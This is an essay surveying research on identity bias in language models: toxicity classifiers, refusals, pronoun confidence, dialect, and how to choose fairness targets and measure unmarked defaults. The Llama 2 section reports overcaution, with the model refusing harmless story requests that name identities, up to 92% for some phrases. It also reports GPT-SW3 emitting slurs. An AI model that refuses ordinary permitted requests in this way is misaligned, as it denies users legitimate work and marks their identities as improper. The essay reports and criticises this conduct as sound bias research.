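Relying on identity words also causes a service to miss abuse that doesn't contain them. In a dataset whose hate speech was mostly implicit, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful statements, though it flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. The service will remain active only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

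General-purpose language models can also moderate text, and Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared six open ones. Each model judged about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks. One of these, ToxiGen, consists of statements about social groups, half of them harmless. The middle column below averages each model's false alarms on the other six benchmarks, which makes it possible to see whether statements about groups caused unusual trouble:

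| Model | False alarms on statements about groups | False alarms on other benchmarks | Hateful statements about groups missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1% | 11% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12% | 16% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 19% | 19% | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33% | 26% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 61% | 37% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 83% | 1% |

Only Mistral clearly did worse on statements about groups than on other text. Llama flagged nearly everything, so its 94% is weak evidence about how it treats identity in particular. Its judgments also depended heavily on the question's layout. On another benchmark, its false alarm rate fell from 97% to 33% when Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag".

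Llama and Mistral flagged one of the set's harmless statements, which describes coming out to one's parents as hard but freeing. But OLMo accepted a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. A low false-alarm rate can therefore simply mean that a model flags very little.

Four classifiers built for moderation raised fewer false alarms, 4% to 19% on average across six benchmarks, but missed 11% to 50% of the harmful content. These figures cover all kinds of content. Since Hu didn't use matched sentences, the study can't show whether "gay" still scores higher than "straight" in these systems.

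### Llama 2's refusals

A model's refusal to write about an identity marks that identity as a problem more openly than a toxicity score does. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2024) encountered such refusals while trying to collect stories for *We Don't Talk About That*. They used the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 (2023) for English and GPT-SW3, from the research organization AI Sweden, for Swedish.

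Their 51 templates were requests such as "Write a story about someone going shopping". They replaced "someone" with phrases such as "a Muslim woman", "a trans Christian" and "a nonbinary person", none of which combined more than two identities. For Llama, they also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. They tested each request with Llama's default system prompt, with a version that asked for creative storytelling, and with none. Each phrase therefore appeared in 51 × 3 = 153 prompts for Llama.

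Llama refused 3.9% of the prompts that named no identity. These refusals came from two of the 51 templates, which asked for a description of someone without talent and a story about a loser. Across the full set of 41 noun phrases, it refused 55.4% of prompts. That set apparently includes "someone" and "a person", so the rate for the 39 phrases that name an identity is probably closer to 58%. Rates for those phrases ranged from 9.8% for "a man" to 92.2% for "a white Christian", with 153 requests for each phrase. Nearly all the templates were harmless ones that Llama had accepted for "someone".

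A simple program counted the refusals by looking for openings such as "I'm sorry, but". Its results matched human judgments in 95% of 200 test cases. The refusal rates somewhat overstate how often users would have received nothing, because they include long replies that began with a refusal but may have gone on to tell a story. This overstatement can't account for the gap between 9.8% and 92.2%.

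Among phrases with a single identity, Llama refused those naming a race most often and those naming a gender least often. It refused phrases about Muslims more often than those about Christians, and phrases about women or non-binary people more often than those about men. But it refused phrases about cisgender people more often than those about transgender people. Combined identities didn't follow the same pattern as single ones. Llama refused "a white person" and "a Black person" at very similar rates, but when the phrase also named a gender, it refused phrases about white people notably more often than those about Black people.

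Devinney and colleagues suggest that groups such as white men so often go unmarked that specifying them draws extra attention to identity, a subject the model's training had discouraged. This would explain why "a white man" caused more refusals than "a Black man", and perhaps why "a cis person" caused more than "a trans person". But Llama misused the word "cis" in its stories, so confusion about the word may have contributed to the "cis" refusals.

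The explanation does not fit the simpler phrases well. Llama refused "a woman" more often than "a man", and "a Muslim" more often than "a Christian". If naming an unmarked identity were enough to raise the refusal rate, the reverse should have happened, and "a white person" should have caused more refusals than "a Black person".

Alternatively, Meta's safety tuning may have made the model sensitive to words for race. Meta tuned Llama with human feedback and also retrained it on examples that focused on safety. If many of those examples concerned racism, the model could have learned to treat any mention of race as a warning sign, just as a toxicity classifier can treat the word "gay" as one. This would fit the high refusal rates for race and the similar rates for white and Black people. By itself, it doesn't explain why those two rates diverged when a gender was added.

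The two explanations may work together. Because writers seldom mention that a man is white, the phrase "a white man" probably appears disproportionately in arguments about race. Safety examples containing it could then have been more hostile than those containing "a Black man", and the model might have learned to avoid the phrase. The effect could be even stronger for "a white Christian". This is speculation, since Devinney and colleagues tested only the tuned version of Llama 2. Running the same prompts on the untuned version would show how much of the pattern came from tuning. Adding phrases such as "a straight man" and "an able-bodied woman" would show whether naming other unmarked identities also causes refusals.

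Whatever their cause, the refusals marked the named identities as exceptions, as the phrase "women doctors" marks women. A request for a story about "someone" going shopping raised no objection, but the same request about a Muslim woman or a white Christian often did. Devinney and colleagues count this as a harm because it presents some identities, and identity in general, as risky. A user who asked for a story about a person like themselves could conclude that the request was improper. The refusals also harm dominant groups, but not equally. A white Christian who asks for a story about "someone" will probably get a character who seems white and Christian anyway, while a Black Muslim probably won't get one who seems Black and Muslim.

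Llama 2 is several generations old, and the study ran each named-identity prompt only once with each system prompt. The results therefore show that safety tuning can have this effect, but not that current models refuse at similar rates.

### Defaults and race in the two models

GPT-SW3 lacked Llama's safety tuning and rarely refused prompts, but its stories were often short and repetitive. When the prompt said only "someone" or "a person", the character was usually a man and seemed to be white, straight, cisgender and Christian. Llama wrote mostly about women, but its characters otherwise seemed to fit the same default. Devinney and colleagues base this on close reading and on a program that groups related words, so they don't give a percentage for each attribute.

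"Sarah" and "John" were by far the most common names in both models, even though GPT-SW3 was writing in Swedish. In the wedding stories the researchers read closely, every couple was a man and a woman, and the text usually described the bride's white dress but not the groom's clothes. In Llama's texts, trans women worried about acceptance or harassment, while other women worried about things like work presentations.

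To study race in Swedish, the researchers generated 900 more texts each about Black, white and Arab characters. The prompts concerned mental illness, losing and conflict with somebody. The researchers then read the texts that described violent crime and noted who had attacked whom. They left out texts that gave both people the same race:

| Main character | Main character is the attacker | Share |
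|---|---|---|
| Black | 78 of 93 texts | 84% |
| Arab | 31 of 45 texts | 69% |
| White | 60 of 93 texts | 65% |

The paper gives 86% for Black characters, but 78 ÷ 93 is 84%. The gap of 19 percentage points between Black and white characters is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But all the texts came from a few prompts, and prompts on other subjects might have produced a different gap.

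The opponent's race differed even more. The model explicitly made the opponent Black in 64% of the violent texts about white characters, and made the opponent white in 37% of those about Black characters. In about half of these cases, the violence was explicitly about race. Only 9.4% of the texts about Arab characters had an opponent from another group.

Devinney and colleagues think this focus on conflict between Black and white people reflects an American point of view. GPT-SW3's training text included a lot of English, and other details in its output support their interpretation. Its white characters played baseball and pickleball, and its Black characters played basketball. The model apparently brought American racial categories into Swedish, along with the names.

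GPT-SW3 also produced racial slurs, usually as insults aimed at the main character, and once refused to write about non-binary people, saying they "are not real". Removing safety tuning would therefore not have been a good remedy for Llama's refusals. A better-tuned model would write the shopping story about the Muslim woman without insulting her.

### Confidence about pronouns

Naming an identity can also affect a task in which it is irrelevant. Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models* by asking models whom a pronoun refers to. Their benchmark, WinoIdentity, contains 245,700 prompts. In one, a physician sees a nurse and calls her to do the CPR, and the model must complete the statement that "her" refers to "the …". The grammar makes "nurse" the only sensible answer, but other sentences require knowledge of the situation.

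The researchers added one of 25 words, such as "young", "White" or "transgender", before an occupation. Combined with male and female pronouns, these words cover all seven of Lorde's attributes. The researchers measured confidence as follows:

confidence = probability of the correct occupation − probability of the other occupation

A score of 1 means that the model gives the right answer with full confidence, 0 means that it favors neither answer, and −1 means that it gives the wrong answer with full confidence. An ideal model would have the same score with and without the extra word.

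All five models had lower confidence on average when the identity word described the correct person. On sentences with only one grammatical answer, Llama 3's average confidence fell from 0.81 to 0.26, though its accuracy fell only from 97% to 94%. Its confidence was 0.74 when the word described the other person. The largest gaps between groups, up to about 0.40, were in Mistral's scores for wealth and body type. Age, nationality and religion generally made less difference. Job stereotypes also affected the results. Mistral's confidence that a female pronoun referred to a mechanic was −0.07 with no identity word, −0.11 for a transgender mechanic and −0.24 for a gay mechanic.

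The models handled dominant groups with more confidence than marginalized ones, but only when the prompt named both. Adding "White", "cisgender" or "heterosexual" lowered confidence compared with leaving the identity out. Khan and colleagues had expected these words to make little difference, because people usually assume these identities without stating them. But naming an unmarked identity marks it, so the models treated "the nurse" and "the White nurse" differently, even if readers would picture both as white.

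Khan and colleagues conclude that the models depend more on memorized sentences than on reasoning, but the scoring method may offer a simpler explanation. The score uses the probability that the next word is the occupation. If a prompt mentions "the young nurse", a model that correctly identifies whom the pronoun means may continue with "young nurse" instead of "nurse", which would lower its score. This would also explain why accuracy fell so little and why adding a word to describe the other person did little harm.

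In a control test, words such as "relaxed", "focused" and "normal" also lowered Llama 3's confidence, to about 0.48, so roughly 60% of the average drop from identity words may come from adding any adjective. Words for disability lowered it further, to 0.25, which this effect doesn't fully explain. They may have made the task harder for the model, or the model may have been more likely to repeat them in its answer. Accepting "the disabled nurse" as a correct answer would help to separate these two explanations.

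The five models date from 2024 or earlier. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) studied a related question, whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and found that most models did worse for female pronouns than for male ones, with the largest difference in Gemma 2.

### Standard English and dialect

The way people write can reveal an identity they never state. Standard American English is the unmarked variety in the United States, so readers seldom think of it as a dialect, though they readily notice African American English or Scottish English. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* describes it as an abstraction that no real community speaks and that people can define only by contrast with the speech of marginalized groups. It is much like Lorde's mythical norm, because few people match it fully, but those who come closest have better access to jobs and education.

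Language models maintain this norm even when users don't follow it. The same paper examines replies to prompts in eight non-standard varieties of English. The replies contained at least 84% fewer features of the variety than the prompts did, and over 96% fewer for Jamaican, Singaporean, Scottish and African American English. Native speakers also rated these replies worse than replies to standard English, by 22% for demeaning content, 16% for stereotyping and 12% for condescension.

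Answering in standard English isn't necessarily a fault. In one study the paper cites, speakers of African American English preferred chatbots that used a standard variety. A company's imitation of someone's dialect can also easily seem like mockery. The lower ratings for respect and comprehension are a clearer problem, because speakers of any dialect presumably want the model to understand them and be polite.

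Filters help create the default identity. Before training a model, developers often remove web pages that contain blocklisted words, which removes a disproportionate amount of non-standard English. If toxicity classifiers then remove harmless text in African American English, the training data will contain less of that dialect in ordinary use. Filters meant to keep out abuse can thus make standard English even more dominant in the model's output.

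Dialect can also affect how a model judges the writer. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that language models associated speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgments. Yet *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (Wang, Clark and Peña, 2026), which summarizes the study, reports that the models' overt statements about African Americans were positive. An evaluator who only asked a model about Black people would therefore have missed the prejudice. Earlier studies showed a similar difference between flattering personas and negative stereotypes.

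Wang and colleagues found no such prejudice in a different test. They had three open models answer emails to a library, signed with names that suggested different races. Classifiers could not reliably predict from the replies which group a name belonged to. This suggests that a name like Malik Robinson did not change the service these models gave. But the emails were all in standard English and differed only in details such as the name and the library, so the test doesn't show how the models would have responded to African American English.

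## What should a model's default be compared with?

A measured default shows whom a model writes about, but not whom it ought to write about. Zheng and colleagues asked six models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each, and women made up between 77% and 100% of each model's characters. To call this a success or a failure of fairness, a researcher needs a comparator, and there are at least three plausible ones:

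- Women are 33.0% of actual US chief executives.
- Women are 49.8% of US residents.
- Women would be 50% if each of two gender categories got an equal share.

All three comparisons show a surplus of women here, but its size varies. A model with 77% women is 44 percentage points above the workforce share and 27 above the resident share. For a less lopsided model, the comparator could also change the direction of the error. If 40% of the executives were women, that would be too many compared with the workforce but too few compared with residents. Someone who wanted fiction to counteract the familiar picture of the male executive might not object to 100%.

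Repeating a prompt reveals the mix of characters a model produces, but neither those characters nor any official statistics can establish what the mix should be. Zheng and colleagues call this the missing-target problem, and they use "target" only for a comparator that a researcher adopts as the standard. Even the representation ratio in the half-million-story study includes a comparator, since its denominator is mostly a census share.

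### Reflecting or correcting the workforce

*Bias Out-of-the-Box* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) compared 396,000 GPT-2 completions of phrases such as "The woman works as a" with US labor statistics. GPT-2's share of women averaged 8.7 percentage points above the real share in jobs where women are less than a quarter of the workforce, and 6.5 points below it in jobs where they are more than three-quarters. GPT-2 therefore separated men's and women's jobs somewhat less than the American economy does.

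The same completions looked worse when Kirk and colleagues asked which jobs women had, instead of who had each job. Five jobs (waitress, nurse, maid, receptionist and teacher) made up 41% of the women's jobs in the completions, while the five most common jobs among real American women make up 17%. The researchers thought a model clearly shouldn't exaggerate the real divisions, but were less sure whether it should reflect or correct them.

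Later researchers have often left the choice of comparison to the user. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, define bias as deviation from a desired distribution, which may be equal shares or real-world shares. In their tests, models that write text word by word showed no gender bias when compared with equal shares but notable bias when compared with workforce shares. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, steer image generators toward a chosen mix, which can be uniform, moderately skewed, or dominated by one group. They include the last setting only to test how well the steering works.

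### From statistics to a target

Zheng and colleagues argue that anyone who scores a model against a target has made four decisions, whether or not they state them:

1. What does the evaluation assess? No single invented executive is an error, so Zheng and colleagues assess how repeated prompts distribute the chance of appearing in a role. They assume that the user wants a character from the present-day world, and they count each main character once.
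2. Whose representation counts? They choose the residents of the place named in the prompt, not the people who currently hold the job.
3. How should the shares be divided? They give every resident equal weight, so each group gets its share of the population. The target for nurses is then the same as the target for executives.
4. Which data supply the numbers? They use censuses and large surveys, and make no comparison where they find no suitable data.

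Equal shares give equal weight to categories instead of people, which is a different answer to the third question. The US census data that Zheng and colleagues use have eight racial and ethnic categories, so each would get 12.5%. But 57.8% of residents are non-Hispanic white and 0.19% are Pacific Islanders, so each Pacific Islander would count about 300 times as much as each white resident. The result also depends on how researchers define the categories. If they split Asian Americans into two categories, the combined Asian share would rise from 12.5% to 22%.

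The choice of data matters too. Zheng and colleagues use a health survey in which 94.3% of American adults are heterosexual, while Gallup's figure is 86%, so a model that matched one source would not match the other.

Even with all four answers, a distance from the target shows unfairness only if two more premises are true. The first is that unfairness, for a collection of invented characters, consists of distance from the best-justified target. The second is that the calculated distance is a good enough estimate of that distance, which requires a large enough sample, data that describe the right public, and a target better justified than every serious rival. Collecting more stories helps only with the sample. Zheng and colleagues don't claim to have examined every rival target, so they report how far models are from population shares without calling the models unfair.

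### Residents or job holders?

The argument for comparing a model's default with population shares starts from the place named in the prompt. On this view, a story about an executive in the United States represents the country's public, meaning the people who live there. If members of some group never appear in a role, the stories imply that their identity is incompatible with it, and someone would have to justify that implication.

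Workforce statistics describe who holds a job now, which depends on schooling, barriers to entry, hiring practices and discrimination. You can't tell from the percentage alone how much each contributed, and a model that matched it would carry all these influences into fiction. If companies refused to hire women as executives, a model that made every fictional executive a man would match the statistics perfectly.

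Zheng and colleagues still accept workforce shares when the purpose is to simulate a workforce or reconstruct the past. Van der Linden and colleagues mention a case where historical accuracy plainly mattered, when Google's Gemini image generator depicted people of color as Nazi soldiers. They also use labor statistics as a description, not an ideal, so that they can ask whether models exaggerate existing divisions between jobs. A comparison with population shares couldn't show this, because those shares are the same for every job.

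The best argument against comparing a model's default with population shares is that the prompt names a job as well as a place. Zheng and colleagues accept as a premise that the wording doesn't require anyone to count residents instead of executives. They also acknowledge that borders, migration and citizenship have shaped who lives in a country.

Zheng and colleagues don't measure age, but it shows the difficulty most clearly. About a fifth of US residents are children, but nobody would want a fifth of fictional chief executives to be children. So a role does limit who should be represented, at least for some attributes, and a critic could argue that qualifications should limit it further. They allow a target based on the people eligible for a role, provided that somebody defends it.

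A critic could also object that a balanced set of fictional executives could mislead people into thinking women already hold half of the top jobs, if stories affect readers as pictures did in the image-search experiment by Kay, Matuszek and Munson. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a related worry about "diversity washing", which signals inclusion without reflecting real proportions. But they also warn that copying real proportions can make inequality seem natural, and they cite research in which people who didn't see themselves in a profession were less likely to consider it attainable. Effects on readers could therefore support comparing a model's default with either real proportions or an equal balance.

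Zheng and colleagues are more convincing about workforce shares than about population shares. Accuracy alone doesn't make labor statistics the right standard, so a researcher who uses them needs a further reason. A researcher who uses population shares needs one too, and that choice assumes the user wants a character who could be anyone in the country. A novelist may want that, but a company inventing typical customers for a payroll program may want people who resemble actual payroll managers. It is seldom clear from a one-line prompt which of these the user wants.

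### Jensen-Shannon divergence

To measure the distance from a target, Zheng and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, as Ghosal and colleagues did for conversation topics. Here it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). It builds on entropy (H), a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread:

H = −sum of p × log₂ p over all categories

Here p is the share of each category. Entropy is 0 when everyone is in one category and 1 when two categories have half each. For a model's distribution P and a comparator Q, the divergence is the entropy of their average, M, minus the average of their entropies:

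divergence = H(M) − [H(P) + H(Q)] ÷ 2

Suppose all of a model's executives are women and the comparator is an even split:

- All women: H(P) = 0
- Even split: H(Q) = 1
- Average of the two, 75% women and 25% men: H(M) = 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 ≈ 0.81
- Divergence ≈ 0.81 − (0 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.31

So even the most one-sided result possible scores only 0.31 against an even split, because half of the comparator still overlaps with it. The same formula gives these scores for other sets of executives:

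| Executives in the stories | Against the workforce (33.0% women) | Against residents (49.8% women) | Against equal shares (50% women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% women | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| All women | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| All men | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The divergence doesn't show which gender is overrepresented, so all-male and all-female sets score the same against an even split. Against the workforce, the all-male set scores much better because most real executives are men. For nurses, the all-female set would score better. If nine in ten nurses were women (a round figure), it would score 0.05 against the workforce and 0.31 against an even split.

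Zheng and colleagues found this effect in US stories whose prompts didn't ask for a gender. Replacing resident shares with workforce shares changed the score for a typical role by 0.14 to 0.17, depending on the model. The average over all six roles rose by only 0.03 to 0.06, because some roles moved closer to the comparator and others moved further from it.

### AP-Bench

Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark, AP-Bench, on this reasoning. It contains 51,840 short stories and character sketches in English. Six models wrote about a doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, chief executive and cleaner in each of 12 places, including India, Nigeria, Brazil and the United States. Half the prompts did not mention identity. The other half told the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, without saying what they should be. Each model answered each prompt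 30 times.

Another model then recorded the identities stated in the text. It was told not to guess from names, jobs or cultural clues, whereas Shieh and colleagues used a name-based method. The main score averages the divergences for race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. It leaves out gender because the official figures record sex, which isn't quite the same.

These are the rounded results for the prompts that asked for identities, starting with the model closest to population shares:

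| Model | Average change in a single comparison | Divergence from equal shares | Divergence from population shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The divergences from population shares range from 0.508 to 0.606, which is far too large to be due to chance. With samples of this size, a model that drew its characters at random from the population would almost always score 0.033 or less.

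Sexual orientation contributed the most, with scores between 0.78 and 0.93. Scores this high are possible only if most characters were not heterosexual. With the US figures, an all-heterosexual cast would score 0.03, while an all-gay or lesbian cast would score 0.93. Amidei and colleagues' persona study also required older models to state an orientation, and most of them nearly always gave heterosexual, so the request alone doesn't explain the reversal. Newer models may have different defaults. The instruction to mention sexuality "naturally" in a story about an engineer may also favor an orientation that seems worth mentioning.

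Sexual orientation also shows why the choice of comparator matters so much. The all-heterosexual cast and the all-gay or lesbian cast would both score 0.55 if compared with equal shares for four categories. Switching from population shares to equal shares would therefore make the all-heterosexual cast look much worse and the all-gay or lesbian cast look much better, even though the stories would be the same.

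Across the benchmark, the same switch changed the scores of individual comparisons, such as religion among nurses in Canada, by an average of 0.279 to 0.355. The overall scores fell by only 0.04 to 0.07 because rises offset some of the falls. Zheng and colleagues also counted comparisons as acceptable if their divergence was at or below a cut-off of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Depending on the model and cut-off, the switch moved between 12.8% and 40.0% of comparisons, weighted as in the main score, from acceptable to unacceptable or the reverse.

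All six models had their best (lowest) scores against a mixture of the comparators, about 60% to 70% of the way from population shares to equal shares. A mixture only 20% of the way was enough to move Llama ahead of Kimi and Qwen ahead of Claude. A developer who chose the comparator after seeing the results could therefore improve a model's score or rank without changing the model.

### What the scores leave out

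The main limitation is that these scores come from prompts that asked for identities. Without that request, a typical set of 30 texts never stated the character's race, religion or sexual orientation. That left only gender to compare, with divergences from 0.116 to 0.291. The main results therefore describe the identities models state when they have to, which may differ from their unstated defaults.

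Asking a model to specify a character's identity can change the identity it chooses. In a separate experiment with nurses, engineers and executives in four places, 79% of Gemini's characters were women when the prompt didn't mention identity, 48% when it asked for a gender, and 67% when it asked for all four attributes. The religions Qwen chose also differed greatly between prompts that asked for religion alone and prompts that asked for all four attributes, with a divergence of 0.449.

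AP-Bench also measures one attribute at a time. If half of a model's characters were white men and the other half were Black women, gender and race would each be evenly split, but there would be no Black men or white women. The score would not detect this, nor would it detect a model that gave every group its proper share but wrote about some of them only in stereotypes.

All the benchmark's prompts are in English and have nearly identical wording. In an earlier test of one DeepSeek model, 68% of characters were women with English prompts and 43% with matching Chinese ones. The program's labels are a smaller concern. One of the researchers checked 432 sampled texts without seeing those labels, and about 90% of them were correct. Random labeling errors wouldn't remove divergences this large, though a second annotator might have caught mistakes that the researcher and the program shared.

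### Lorde's norm and population shares

Lorde described an ideal backed by power, which isn't defined by how many people fit it. A census could help count the Americans who do, probably fewer than one in a hundred, but if twice as many fit it, they could still have the same advantages.

Distance from population shares therefore does not measure closeness to the mythical norm, and the two can conflict. An all-heterosexual American cast matches Lorde's norm completely on sexuality and scores an almost perfect 0.03, while an all-female set of executives departs from her norm on gender and scores 0.31. When most people have the favored attribute, a model can leave out nearly everyone who lacks it and still look accurate.

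Being few in number is also different from lacking power. Zheng and colleagues note that a small group may face no disadvantage and that institutions may exclude a large one. Lorde's examples of people whom society treats as surplus include women, working-class people, older people and Black people, who together far outnumber everyone else. A rule that favored every small group could benefit billionaires but would leave out women because they are not a small group.

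Someone could design a target to counteract the norm, by giving chosen groups extra weight:

corrected share = weight × population share ÷ sum of weight × population share over all groups

If a group is 10% of the population and has a weight of 3, while everyone else has a weight of 1, its target share is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. The designer would have to defend the choice of groups, the size of the weights and the smaller share left for everyone else. Lorde gives no weights in her speech. She also warns that the tokenism sometimes extended to women of color "is not an invitation to join power". A story can make a Black woman chief executive and still leave every important decision to a white man on the board, and a count of executives would not show that he holds the power.

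Comparing a model's output with population shares can still reveal omissions, which Lorde cared about. She complained that literature courses left out women of color, and a tally of reading lists could have documented that. If a group makes up a tenth of a country's people but almost never appears in a model's stories about that country, the shortfall is a reason to ask why, even though it doesn't show who has power in the stories.

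## Does the mythical norm give a usable test?

Comparing a model's stories with population shares can reveal who is missing from them, but not whom they treat as standard. Lorde offered no procedure for identifying the norm and expected her listeners to recognize it from experience. Her idea and the linguistic idea of markedness do suggest several things an evaluator could look for. The resulting test works reasonably well for one attribute at a time if the evaluator reports its parts separately, although one of those parts fails.

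### Five signs

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether being white is the unmarked standard in a model's stories. Five signs would count in favor:

| Sign | What the evaluator does | Result that would suggest whiteness is the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Sends an unspecified prompt many times and counts the characters | Most characters are white |
| Mention | Counts how often the text states an identity when a character has it | Stories seldom call white characters white but often call Black characters Black |
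| Resemblance | Compares texts from unspecified prompts with texts from named-identity prompts | The unspecified texts are most like those about white people |
| Explanation | Looks for reasons that the plot gives for a character's presence or success | A white surgeon is simply a surgeon, while a Black surgeon has beaten the odds |
| Refusal | Sends named-identity prompts and counts refusals | The model writes about "a white man" as readily as about "a man" |

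Researchers have already used most of these signs separately. An ordinary audit of defaults measures frequency, the age-lean formula measures resemblance, and the Llama 2 study counted refusals.

Explanation is the least developed sign, though Sojib and colleagues give good examples of it. In one GPT-5 story, an older woman learns to present "without apologizing for her age". In a Gemini story, an older man receives an "Innovation Lead" award, which the story contrasts with a retirement plaque. Both stories flatter their characters while relying on readers to expect less of them.

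An evaluator could check for this by changing the character's identity and seeing whether the sentence still makes sense. A woman of 22 might have reason to apologize for her age, but a woman of 40 would have no obvious reason to. The unmarked age for giving presentations may therefore be higher than the 30 or so that models usually give their characters.

### Mention asymmetry

The mention sign needs a formula, because a raw count of identity words would mostly show which characters are common:

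mention rate = characters whose identity the text states ÷ all characters with that identity

mention asymmetry = mention rate of one identity − mention rate of another

Suppose a model writes 1,000 stories about a surgeon, 700 with a woman and 300 with a man (all the figures in this example are invented). The text remarks on gender for 210 of the women, with phrases such as "a female surgeon" or "the only woman in the operating room", and for 6 of the men:

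- Women: 210 ÷ 700 = 30%
- Men: 6 ÷ 300 = 2%
- Mention asymmetry: 30 − 2 = 28 percentage points

Women are the frequency default here by more than two to one, yet they are the marked identity. Someone who only counted characters would conclude that the model favors women as surgeons, and would miss that nearly a third of the stories about them treat a woman surgeon as something to remark on. The margin of error is about ±4 points, so chance couldn't explain the difference.

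The evaluator also has to decide what counts as stating an identity. "She" reveals a surgeon's gender, but English grammar all but requires a pronoun, so counting pronouns would push both rates close to 100% and hide the asymmetry. The rule for partners should treat "her wife" and "her husband" alike, counting both as statements of a woman's sexuality or counting neither. A coder (the person or program that labels the stories) might count only "her wife", which would create an asymmetry through uneven labeling.

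### The problem of coding what is unstated

The surgeon example works because pronouns reveal the characters' gender even when the text doesn't remark on it. English pronouns don't indicate race, but calculating a mention rate for white characters requires counting those whose race the text never states.

A coder who accepts only explicit evidence of race can't test whether stories mention race less often for white characters than for Black characters. This coder identifies a character as white or Black only when the text states it, so the mention rate is 100% for both groups and the difference is zero whatever the stories are like.

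A coder who infers race from names or tone has the opposite problem. Suppose that 1,000 stories state that 5 characters are white and 45 are Black, and leave the race of the other 950 unstated (again, invented figures). The result depends on what the coder assumes about the 950:

| Assumption about the 950 | Black mention rate | White mention rate | Mention asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are white | 100% | 0.5% | 99.5 points |
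| 20% are Black, the rest white | 19.1% | 0.7% | 18.5 points |
| 90% are Black, the rest white | 5% | 5% | 0 |

A coder who takes every unlabeled character to be white will find an almost perfect asymmetry, because the assumption guarantees it.

The assumption doesn't have to be exact. One identity has a higher mention rate than another whenever it makes up a larger share of the stated characters than of the unstated ones. Black characters are 45 of the 50 stated characters, or 90%, so their mention rate is still higher unless at least 90% of the unstated characters are Black too. A researcher can therefore report the range of guesses under which the result holds instead of defending one guess.

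However, some of the 950 characters may have no race at all, because they are invented and, on Waugh's zero-interpretation, "a surgeon" could be anybody. If so, there is no true number for the coder to estimate. Researchers can still study how the model would continue the story and whom readers picture.

### How studies have handled it

Existing studies have tried at least six ways around the problem:

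| Approach | Study | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only explicit statements | Zheng and colleagues | Can't detect identities that go unstated |
| Assign probabilities based on first names | Shieh and colleagues | Relies on who has the name in real life |
| Keep unclear cases separate | Gillespie | Leaves the "presumably straight" couples undecided |
| Estimate from context and rate confidence | Sojib and colleagues | Needs clues that are not themselves stereotypes |
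| Make the model state an identity | van der Linden and colleagues | Turns an unstated identity into a stated one |
| Interpret names and tone | McKenna and Tshuma | Treats a story's likeness to white characters' stories as evidence of whiteness |

Sojib and colleagues took the most precautions. They had Claude code each story in a separate session, without telling it which model had written the story or which age the prompt had asked for. Claude also rated its confidence in each age estimate, and its high-confidence estimates had the same median as the ages stated in the stories.

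This approach suits age because a first job or a retirement party is good evidence of how old someone is. Stories contain fewer such clues about race. A coder who decides that a character is Black because the story is set in a township is relying on the association that the study is supposed to test.

Making the model state an identity avoids guesswork but can change the answer, as it did in AP-Bench. This may be one reason van der Linden and colleagues found too few white workers, while Shieh and colleagues' name-based method found too many white characters. The two studies also used different models, prompts and points of comparison.

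### Direct measurements

A brief search found no study of how often generated stories call a white character white or a straight character straight. The closest figures for text come from the half of AP-Bench whose prompts don't mention identity. In that half, a typical set of 30 texts never stated a character's race. In each model's highest set, the number of texts that stated race ranged from 2 of 30 for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 9 of 30 for Llama 4 Maverick.

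These texts state race so rarely that they can show little mention asymmetry. If each text had a 2.3% chance of stating a race, about half of all sets would contain no statement, so the typical rate is probably no higher than 2.3%. Suppose readers would take 30% of the characters to be people of color, and every statement of race was about one of them. Their mention rate would still be only 2.3 ÷ 30, or about 8%. The asymmetry could be larger if fewer characters were people of color, or in stories longer than these, which were limited to 120 or 170 words. Zheng and colleagues also counted only labels that matched official categories.

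Zheng and colleagues made one exception to their rule against inference, for sexual orientation. If a text gave the gender of both the character and the character's partner, the coder could infer the character's orientation. This produced 748 labels among the 25,920 texts from prompts that didn't mention identity, or about 3%. They acknowledge that the inference is imperfect, since a woman with a wife may be bisexual. They don't report how many of the 748 characters were straight.

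A much clearer measurement exists for images. CLIP is an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, had it choose between "a photo of a person" and captions that named a race or ethnicity. It chose "person" for 47.9% of white people, and for 5.0% or less of Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian, and Latino or Hispanic people. The mention asymmetry, or the gap in how often it chose a racial caption, was therefore at least 42.9 percentage points.

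This calculation is possible because the researchers already had a racial category for each person in the photographs. But CLIP is an older model that matches captions to pictures, so the result doesn't show how a current model writes stories.

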